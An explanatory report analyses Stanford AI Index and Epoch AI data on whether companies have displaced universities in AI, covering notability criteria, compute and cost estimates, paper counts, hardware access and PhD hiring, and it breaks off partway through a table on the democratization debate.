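# What Stanford AI Index and Epoch AI data show about industry and academia in AI

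## Who compiles these figures, and what do they count?

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and the computing that goes into them. These two sources supply the most quoted figures on whether companies have displaced universities in AI. This is part of a wider argument about AI's effect on science. Some people expect AI to spread scientific capability, because researchers anywhere can use or download models that others paid to build. Others expect it to concentrate that capability in the few companies that can afford to build the models. Both sides cite the same charts, which depend on a few definitions and estimates.

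### The two organizations and their data

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page lists past editions from 2017 onward. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, with nine chapters that range from research and development to public opinion, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). A steering committee of academics and company staff leads the work. Its members include Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The report mostly compiles data from other organizations, including Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey, but its staff also count some things themselves, such as research papers.

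Epoch AI, one of the organizations that collect these figures, started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who recorded details of machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It became a formal organization after a 2022 paper on trends in computing. Its largest funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models Epoch AI tracks. The same page lists the AI Index as a partner in 2024/25 on a joint report about the cost of AI development. These ties matter less for a count of models than they would for a verdict on one company's product, because anyone can download Epoch AI's records and repeat the count.

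Every chart of notable models in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of its 2026 report, credits Epoch AI as the source. Stanford HAI drew the charts from a copy of Epoch AI's database made on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding models, including older ones, so the count for a given year can change from one edition to the next. Our World in Data's similar chart, *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, also uses Epoch AI's data, from a copy made on 26 November 2026. Because all three organizations use the same database, their agreement on who builds notable models is not independent confirmation.

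The AI Index figures on the jobs of new PhDs appear in its seventh chapter, Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026). They come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends each year to departments that grant computing PhDs in the United States and Canada. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* describes the 55th round. These figures do not rely on Epoch AI's data, so they can serve as a separate check on conclusions drawn from the model counts.

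### What makes a model notable

A model here is a program that has learned from data. Epoch AI includes a model in its database if it has a learning component, has actually been trained, and has reliable documentation showing that it exists. Purely theoretical designs are excluded, even famous ones. The database held 3,731 models when Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that describes its fields, was written, and 1,128 of them were labeled "notable". The AI Index charts count only the notable models.

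A model needs to meet just one criterion to be notable. The current list, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, is as follows:

- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost of more than $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater.
- More than one million monthly active users.
- State-of-the-art performance, which normally means the best result of its time on a recognized benchmark, or standard test. A benchmark counts as recognized if it has at least 100 citations, or at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a reputable peer-reviewed publication behind it.
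- Historical significance at an equivalent level. This covers early neural networks that performed worse than rival methods but shaped later work.
- The discretion of Epoch AI's staff, for models they judge as notable as the rest. One example they give is a model that offers the best performance for its cost on an important task, without the highest score.

Epoch AI lists Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as notable for its citations, cost, use and historical significance. It records 16,911 citations for the model and a training cost of about $1.1 million. The same training budget might not meet the cost threshold today. The threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher, so it rises with each new record once that model has cost more than $100 million. The citation threshold is fixed, but a paper needs time to reach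 it.

Epoch AI's pages give different thresholds for citations. The database's main page still puts the threshold at 1,000. It also has two lists of criteria, only one of which includes training cost. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose entries run to July 2025, doesn't record a change from 1,000 to 5,000, so it is unclear which threshold applied to the snapshot that Stanford HAI took in February 2026. The difference matters because a citation criterion favors published research.

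Finding models and deciding which to add first also involve judgment. Epoch AI's staff use literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements, news coverage, contributors' suggestions and a weekly automated web search. They aim to add prominent releases within days, while lesser-known models may take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, weaker for specialized fields such as audio, and sparse before 2010, where the entries come mostly from textbooks and reviews. Epoch AI calls the list "non-exhaustive", and Stanford HAI warns that it is manually curated and "not a census of all AI models". A sector's percentage of notable models is therefore its share of a hand-compiled list whose rules favor prominence, not a measure of how much AI research it does.

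### How a model gets its sector

Epoch AI assigns each model to a sector based on its authors' affiliations. A model counts as industry if its authors work for private companies, as academia if they work for universities or other academic institutions, and as an industry-academia collaboration if at least 30% come from each side. A model with seven company authors and three university authors is therefore a collaboration, but if one of the three worked for the company instead, the model would miss the threshold and presumably count as industry.

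The database has finer labels than the charts. It separates industry-leaning collaborations from academia-leaning ones and has further categories for nonprofits and research collectives. Stanford HAI reduces these labels to industry, academia, industry-academia collaboration and other. Our World in Data groups them differently, putting any combination with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other", so its columns may not match those of the AI Index even for the same year.

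In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the sector field as filled automatically from the list of organizations behind a model, but the 30% rule requires a count of individual authors, and the page has no explanation of how the two fit together. The label records only where the authors worked, not who paid for the computers or where the authors were trained.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

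Many comparisons between companies and universities concern the scale of models more than their number. Scale is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A multiplication is often followed immediately by an addition, and some software counts the pair as one operation, but Epoch AI counts two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chip makers usually count two when they state the speed of their hardware, so Epoch AI does the same.

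If the developers publish the total, Epoch AI enters it. Often they do not, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out ways to work it out. The preferred one is to count the operations from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

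training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other main method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by their utilization, the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2-70B on a type of Nvidia chip that Epoch AI rates at 311.84 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 40% utilization, that gives about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two methods' results differ by about 9% and would match at a utilization of 43–44%.

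The two results are close, considering that the calculations share almost no inputs. But Epoch AI chose the example because Llama 2-70B is one of the best-documented recent models. Many of the largest systems lack the published details that either method needs. Stanford HAI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. In such cases, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undocumented model's score. This estimate assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its rivals.

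Epoch AI grades its records by how far off it thinks they might be. Each grade has an error range that Epoch intends as a 90% confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its range.

| Grade | True value probably within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Figures reported directly, or only a minor assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | 10 | Some important detail missing, such as the number format the chips used |
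| Speculative | about 30 | Credible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

The factors apply in both directions, so a Confident estimate of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP means somewhere between 2.8 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 could mean anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, roughly a thousandfold range. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The uncertainty also differs between sectors, since a university group that publishes its parameter count and dataset size gets a narrower range than a company that publishes neither. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models have any figure for training compute.

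How much this matters depends on the comparison. Epoch AI calculates that training the Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Llama 2-70B took about 120,000 times as much, a gap too large for any plausible error to reverse. The ranking of the largest models at any one time is much less certain.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, although the *Records* page gives the top five. That threshold rises as developers build larger models, while the threshold for "large-scale" models is fixed at 10^23 FLOP. Neither term means the same as "notable". The AI Index charts of notable models include the Transformer, which used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute required for a large-scale model. Llama 2-70B used about eight times the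 large-scale threshold, but Epoch AI's record for it has no frontier mark.

The AI Index itself conflates the terms. The first of the top takeaways in Stanford HAI's full report is about "notable frontier models", but the chart behind it counts notable models of every size. Epoch AI's *Records* page counts only 138 frontier models, compared with 1,128 notable models.

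## How many leading models and papers come from universities?

Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 55 notable models from industry (90.2%), five industry-academia collaborations, one industry-government collaboration, and none from academia alone. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 from industry (91.6%), one from academia, five collaborations and two others. But universities still write most AI papers, and more of the most-cited ones than companies do.

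The latest full year is 2025. The Our World in Data chart also covers 2026, but its data for that year are incomplete, and the history of earlier counts suggests they will stay incomplete well into 2027.

The academia count leaves out models that universities built with companies. In 2024, when the count was zero, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley each helped build two notable models. In 2025, when the count was one, Tsinghua University helped build four and the University of Illinois three. Including these collaborations raises the count to 5 of 61 notable models (8%) in 2024 and 6 of 95 (6%) in 2025. A few more may be counted under industry because of the 30% rule for collaborations.

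### How much the counts change between editions

Stanford HAI took its snapshots of the database on 17 March 2025 and 12 February 2026. The table compares the number of notable models in each edition for the same years.

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 | +1 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 | +1 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
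| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |

These totals come from charts of how developers release their models. They may differ from the totals in the sector charts because some models in the database have no release type. The two totals match for the newest year in each edition (61 and 95).

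Stanford HAI's 2025 edition reported a sharp drop in releases of leading models, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024, and suggested causes such as larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. Over eleven months, the total for 2024 grew by 61%, to 98. The newer data also put the 2023 total at 119, which makes the drop less than half as steep. The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 to 95, which a much smaller revision could reverse.

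Many of the late additions for 2024 seem to be Chinese. The 2025 edition lists 15 notable models from China for 2024. The 2026 edition lists 30 for 2025, and Stanford HAI says releases fell from the previous year in all major regions. If that is right, China's 2024 total must now be above 30, so the first count missed more than half of its models. Stanford HAI had warned in 2025 that the list might overlook countries whose releases get less coverage.

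The counts in earlier editions were further off. The 2023 edition had 32 industry models and three academic ones for 2022, according to Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023), while the list for that year now has 91 models of all kinds.

It is unclear how this changed the academic count for 2024, because Stanford HAI labels only the newest year on its sector charts and gives no revised 2024 figure in its text. If none of the original 61 models were removed, industry's share of the 98 would be between 56%, if all 37 additions came from outside industry, and 94%, if they all came from companies.

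The two editions' tallies by organization, which cover every year since 2014, give no sign that the first count missed a large group of university models. The seven universities that appear in both tallies went from 140 credits to 148 in total, and Tsinghua's four models from 2025 account for half of that rise. Nvidia's tally rose from 17 to 29, and only two of the 12 extra models date from 2025, so the other ten are older. The evidence is limited, because universities outside the top 20 could have gained more and the tallies don't show which year an older model belongs to.

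The drop for 2018 may have a different cause. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, uses the lower of Epoch AI's two citation thresholds and has no cost criterion. If Epoch AI switched to its current criteria between the two snapshots, that would have removed older papers with a moderate number of citations and added expensive recent models. This roughly fits the table, where 2016–2020 lost models and later years gained them. The switch would also have shifted the rules in companies' favor between the two editions. However, the date of the switch is unknown, and companies lost older models too. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, but its total since 2014 rose by four, from 187 to 191, so at least eight of its earlier models had left the list.

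### How the criteria favor companies

Companies can meet two of the notability criteria much more easily than universities can. Few university groups can spend $1 million on training one model, and a company with an existing product can reach a million users within weeks. For this reason, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) dropped the criteria for wide use and notable deployment from its analysis. It found that many of the models that qualified only under those criteria came from companies, such as the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E and the protein-structure model AlphaFold2.

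Citations should be the criterion that suits universities best, but a university model that depends on them may need years to qualify, while an expensive company model can qualify on the day it comes out. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that its count of zero for 2024 means Epoch AI had not identified any academic model as notable, not that universities had produced none. It adds that papers introducing important designs may take years to become prominent.

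This delay makes industry's share for the newest year look higher than it will later. Stanford HAI put that share at 60% for 2023 and nearly 90% for 2024. Some of the increase is probably due to the delay, since the 2023 models had had an extra year to collect citations.

Epoch AI's search for new models also leans toward companies, because announcements and press coverage quickly bring their models to its attention. Recent models are harder to judge. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) quotes an older description of the dataset, in which the compilers wrote that for models from 2020 onward "we fall back to a subjective selection".

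None of this can explain the whole gap. Any model with the best result on a recognized benchmark meets the state-of-the-art criterion, whatever it cost, and companies have come to dominate there too. Across 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition and machine translation, companies held the best result, alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time in the early 2020s.

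### The models that use the most computing

Universities once built most of the models trained with the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues started from about 650 notable models in the dataset that later grew into Epoch AI's database. They dropped the criteria for use and deployment, and defined "highly cited" relative to other machine learning papers from the same five-year period so that recent papers had a fair chance to qualify. They then took the quarter of models with the most training compute for their time and sorted them by type of team.

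The share of these models that came from academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. The share from teams made up only of company researchers reached around 81% in 2022, and collaborations had accounted for about 20% since 2012. The method removes the user criterion and reduces the citation delay, so those two biases cannot explain the decline. However, the analysis is not independent of Epoch AI, because it uses the same data and two of its authors, including Besiroglu, had posts there.

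The gap was widest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabeled data, as language models do. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone. The largest model that a university-led team trained on unlabeled data was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although the team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, training the model took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

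The result is even more lopsided among the ten largest models in the same dataset. Industry's share of these, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Size here means the number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute.

Both series end before GPT-4 came out in 2023, and no one appears to have updated them with the same methods. Universities' share of the largest models is now close to zero. Only one of the 95 models counted for 2025 came from academia alone. If every model had a compute estimate, the top quarter would be about 24 models, so academia's share of it could be at most about 4%. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI also finds industry at the highest levels of training compute. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it exhaustively checked seven developers, all companies, because they were known to have enough hardware.

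### Papers

Universities still publish most AI papers. They wrote 68.1% in 2024, compared with 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from industry and 4.6% from nonprofits. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI papers in computer science for that year in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, and calculated these shares after excluding papers whose authors had no known affiliation. The excluded group may be large, since OpenAlex listed no author country for 39.3% of the papers, about twice the proportion of the year before.

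Stanford HAI seems to have recalculated the whole series, so it would be a mistake to compare the 68.1% with the previous edition's figure. In 2025, Stanford HAI put academia's share at 84.9% for 2023 and 85.9% for 2013. A fall of 17 points in one year, after a decade of almost no change, is hard to believe. The new chart also starts in 2013, but its scale stops at 70%, which is too low to show the earlier figures.

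A count of all papers weights minor and major papers equally. Companies had a larger role at leading AI conferences, where the share of papers with at least one company co-author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford HAI also tracks the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, and the table shows who wrote them.

| Authors' sector | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 34 | 27 | 42 | not given |
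| Industry only | 17 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Industry and academia | 31 | 35 | 25 | not given |
| Other sectors and combinations | 18 | 17 | 26 | not given |

The figures for 2022 add up to 98 because two papers had authors from an unknown sector. For 2024, the report's text gives only the industry count and states that academia produced the most papers. The chart that should show the full split by sector appears to repeat the one for countries.

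The industry-only row understates companies' influence because it excludes joint papers, just as the academia count in the model data understates universities' influence. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, more than the six in the entire industry-only category. In 2022, companies wrote 19 papers alone and 35 with universities, together more than half of the total.

### Do companies simply publish less?

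Industry-only papers in the top 100 fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, with almost all of the drop in 2023. Stanford HAI suggested that many company labs now publish less often or disclose fewer details. Disclosing fewer details is a weak explanation on its own, because a paper can leave out a lot and still be widely cited. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was one of the most-cited papers of 2023, even though outsiders still have to estimate the model's training compute from secondhand reports. The number of industry papers in the top 100 would therefore depend on whether companies publish at all.

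The other explanations fit the data less well. If companies had started publishing more with universities, joint papers should have increased, but they fell from 35 to 25 between 2022 and 2023. Some company work may have moved into other collaborations, such as papers with government institutes, but these rose by less than industry-only papers fell.

China's growing role doesn't explain the drop either. Chinese papers are less likely than American ones to come from companies, so a shift toward China would lower industry's count. But China had 34 of the top 100 papers in both 2022 and 2023, and rose to 41 only in 2024, after the drop.

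The number of AI papers grew by 19.7% in 2023, too slowly to explain why industry-only papers in the top 100 fell by almost two-thirds.

Citation counts also change over time, which could distort the newest year's figures. The national totals suggest this effect is small. Between the two editions, the number of American papers in the top 100 went from 59 to 58 for 2022 and stayed at 50 for 2023.

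Companies were releasing more notable models during the drop, so they probably hadn't lost research capacity. They were also less open about their work than universities before the drop. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2018 and 2021. University-only teams released their code about 81% of the time. The estimated rate for company-only teams was 32 percentage points lower, or roughly 49%.

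Less publishing is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Counting the papers each large company published every year would test it directly. Industry's share of all AI papers can't replace that count, because its apparent rise, from 7.1% for 2023 in Stanford HAI's previous edition to 11.5% for 2024, comes from the same break in the series as academia's apparent fall.

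## Can universities afford the computing and keep the people?

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, far more than a university research group can spend. The typical academic works with one to eight chips, enough for a lot of published AI research but not for building a leading model. Most new AI PhDs still join companies, but the number taking academic jobs nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

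### Two ways to price a training run

Both methods start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The simpler one multiplies chip-hours by the hourly cloud rental price for that type of chip at the time. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI used this method for the 2024 edition of the AI Index. The method tends to overstate what large developers pay, because they usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

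The other method counts only the value that the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, prefer this one. They take the price of the chips, add the rest of the servers and the network that links them, and assume that the hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. The hardware part of the calculation is roughly:

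hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and depreciation at an annual rate of 0.32 compounds to a 28% loss over twelve months.

Training Llama 2-70B, for example, took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported in *$100K or 100 Days* that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. That rent is $1.86 per chip-hour, or $3.2 million for the whole run. A purchase price of $200,000 is $25,000 per chip, or about $31,000 with the network, and training would use up about $1.9 million of the hardware's total value. Epoch AI's own estimate for the model is lower still, at about $1.1 million, probably because the A100 had been on sale for more than two years and had already lost value when training began.

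The gap is larger for some of the best-known models. The 2024 AI Index used rental prices to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Cottier and colleagues used depreciation and electricity, and estimated $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, so even which model cost more depends on the method. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips that it designs but doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues valued these chips at about $5,000 each, based partly on manufacturing costs, while a rental price includes Google's profit margin. A university would have to pay that margin, so the higher figures are a better guide to what it would spend on the same training run.

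The 2025 edition of the AI Index added an estimate of $170 million for training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Stanford HAI seems to have dropped the training cost estimates since then. The research chapter of the 2026 edition covers the power use and carbon emissions of training but has no section on cost.

Both methods count only the cost of the final training run, leaving out salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimated some of these costs for four models and concluded that developers used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run required. Counting this extra computing raised the hardware cost of GPT-4 to about $90 million. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost of developing each model.

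Counting only depreciation also understates the initial investment. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million they assigned to the training run. A company can spread that investment over later models and paying customers, but a university training one large model would have no comparable use for the chips afterward.

### How fast costs and computing are growing

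The growth rate is nearly the same whichever method is used to estimate training costs. Cottier and colleagues found that costs among 41 frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave a factor of 2.5.

Later estimates are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports growth equivalent to a factor of 2.8 per year for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, gives a factor of 3.5. Over five years, costs would grow about 80-fold at a factor of 2.4 per year and more than 500-fold at 3.5. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since the original rate rises to about 3 when models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, are excluded.

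The higher rate fits Epoch AI's other figures. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If compute grows by a factor of 5 and its unit price falls by a factor of 1.49, spending has to grow by a factor of about 3.4. This is only a rough check because the periods differ. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 per year since 2010, and it attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

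The highest estimated cost of a single model has risen more slowly. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the top estimate in Epoch AI's database has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026. That is closer to a doubling each year. Cottier and colleagues had projected a cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The top estimate may be too low, because several leading companies no longer disclose the details needed to estimate their models' costs.

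A university group with a flat budget gets 49% more computing each year because chips improve, while the leading developers use five times as much as the year before. The gap widens by a factor of about 3.4 per year, or more than 400 over five years. To keep pace, the group would have to multiply its budget by about 3.4 every year, and few public budgets grow that fast.

Some companies' budgets have grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals presumably cover both training models and serving customers, so they aren't comparable with the price of a single training run.

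### Who owns the machines

Companies now own most of the large computers built for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started running. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership or funding made up the rest.

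The public share includes governments as well as universities, so the universities' part must be smaller than 15%, perhaps much smaller. The largest public system in the data, El Capitan, belongs to the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of the largest company system, xAI's Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They think the data may understate companies' share, because governments publish more about their systems. The 1% threshold, however, lowers the public share by excluding many smaller university clusters. By March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them to qualify. It would take a large number of the excluded clusters to change the public share much.

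Newer estimates from Epoch AI, based on chip sales, also show that a few companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes smaller cloud companies, Chinese buyers, AI developers that own their chips, and a broad "Other" category that contains scientific research organizations. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for those organizations.

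A company can build a leading model without owning a supercomputer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and in Epoch AI's ownership data, rented chips are listed under the cloud company. Universities can rent from the same cloud companies, so their main obstacle is money. In a survey of academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

### What academics have to work with

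The 50 respondents to that April 2024 survey came from 35 institutions and were mostly PhD students. They could typically use between one and eight chips for days at a time, and those with better access could keep them for weeks. Only 10% had access to the H100, Nvidia's newest data-center chip at the time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and it may overrepresent people with complaints because the researchers recruited through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth.

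A larger study found similar results. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The papers were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Academics led most of them, and the median paper used four chips. But only about one paper in six stated how many chips it used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. For the 140 papers where they could compare the survey answer with the paper, 46% of authors said they had used more chips than the paper indicated and 15% said fewer. The true median may therefore be somewhat higher than four.

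Four A100s would need about 32,000 years to match the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably used more. Four A100s have a combined top speed of about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 5 × 10^14 at 40% utilization, so the run would take them about 10^12 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for larger systems and for Llama 2-70B, ignoring limits on memory.

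| Hardware | Time to train Llama 2-70B | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, a typical academic allocation | 54 years | 32,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s, planned for all Swiss universities to share | 2.4 days | 4 years |
| About 200,000 H100-class chips, xAI's Colossus in March 2025 | 3 hours | 72 days |

The Swiss figures assume that one project has the whole cluster to itself. Even then, training Grok 4 would take so long that the model would be out of date well before it was finished. But the same cluster could train a model like Llama 2-70B, a leading open-weight model of 2023, in a few days. A shared national system can therefore bring universities to within a few years of the leaders, while a typical research group is too far behind for the comparison to be useful.

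Research groups can still train small models. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on different chips, using various combinations of methods that save time or memory, to estimate how long full runs would take. They estimated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days, almost three times as many chip-days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four chips, longer than most of the academics surveyed could keep them.

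The papers that Hao and colleagues collected fit these limits. Only 13% were about pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. Almost half were about how finished models behave or run, and researchers most often used models from Meta's open-weight Llama family. This helps explain how universities can write most AI papers while building almost none of the largest models.

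The median of four chips may understate what researchers need, because accepted papers come only from projects that people could carry out. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language-technology researchers, found that 57.4% of participants had been unable to run experiments for lack of computing, and that 87.8% of participants shared 9.7% of the available chips. Chip counts also don't account for differences in speed. Hao and colleagues found no consistent difference between academia and industry in the number of chips used, but companies dominated the top range of total processing power.

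More computing seems to help slightly with publication. At ICLR, the one conference in the study that publishes its rejected papers, accepted papers used more chips on average than rejected ones, but the two sets overlapped heavily. Papers from groups with more processing power also received more citations. Neither result shows that the chips were the cause, since well-funded groups also tend to have larger teams and better-known researchers.

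### Where new PhDs go

Companies compete with universities for people as well as chips. The table shows how many new AI PhDs in the Taulbee Survey took first jobs in industry, academia or government, according to Stanford HAI.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 178 | 65% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
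| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Industry's share of new PhDs fell by 12 percentage points in the two years after its 2022 peak, but this only returned it to its 2017 level. Companies hired slightly more new PhDs over those two years, while academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

The 2026 edition also has a lower figure for industry in 2024, 62.75%, because the denominator includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. The percentages in that chart imply 459 graduates instead of 442, so 17 were in this extra group. Comparing 62.75% with the 77% for 2022 would overstate the fall, because the 77% leaves these graduates out.

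Stanford HAI's own summary confuses numbers with shares. The number going to industry barely changed, but one of the chapter's highlights says the "share going to industry has stayed flat". Since 2022, the number of academic jobs has nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, while academia's share has risen by about half, from 22% to 33%. The text describes the share as nearly doubling. Academia also took most of the growth, not "all" of it as the highlight claims.

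Stanford HAI argues that the shift "challenges the narrative" of a brain drain from universities. The figures only partly support this. Industry still hires about two new AI PhDs for every one who goes into academia. The survey covers only the United States and Canada, and departments choose whether to respond, so some of the growth could come from changes in which departments took part. Academic jobs may also include temporary postdoctoral positions. If postdocs make up much of the increase, some of them could join companies within a few years, and the figures on first jobs would not show the move.

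These figures also exclude professors who leave for companies later in their careers. A university could hire more new PhDs and still lose the senior researchers who would have trained the next group of students. Testing the brain-drain claim properly would require a count of professors moving in each direction and data on where PhDs work five or ten years after graduating.

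## What do the two sides of the democratization debate take from the figures?

People use "democratizing AI" to mean different things, so the same figures can support opposite conclusions. It can mean that more people can build leading models, that more people can use them for science, or that people outside the companies can inspect the models and influence what researchers work on. Universities can gain in one of these senses while losing in another.

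Even people who share the same concern define democratization differently. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, quote a definition about building AI, "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems". *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), which cites their work, describes the aim as making it possible "to create and use deep learning for everyone". Adding "use" matters because a downloadable model lets people use AI they could not have built.

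### The case that AI is concentrating

Ahmed and Wahed studied how deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, had changed who publishes. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. Their starting point was 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Using the non-AI conferences as a comparison, they estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without deep learning. The table shows the difference between the actual numbers and that estimate.

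| Group | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
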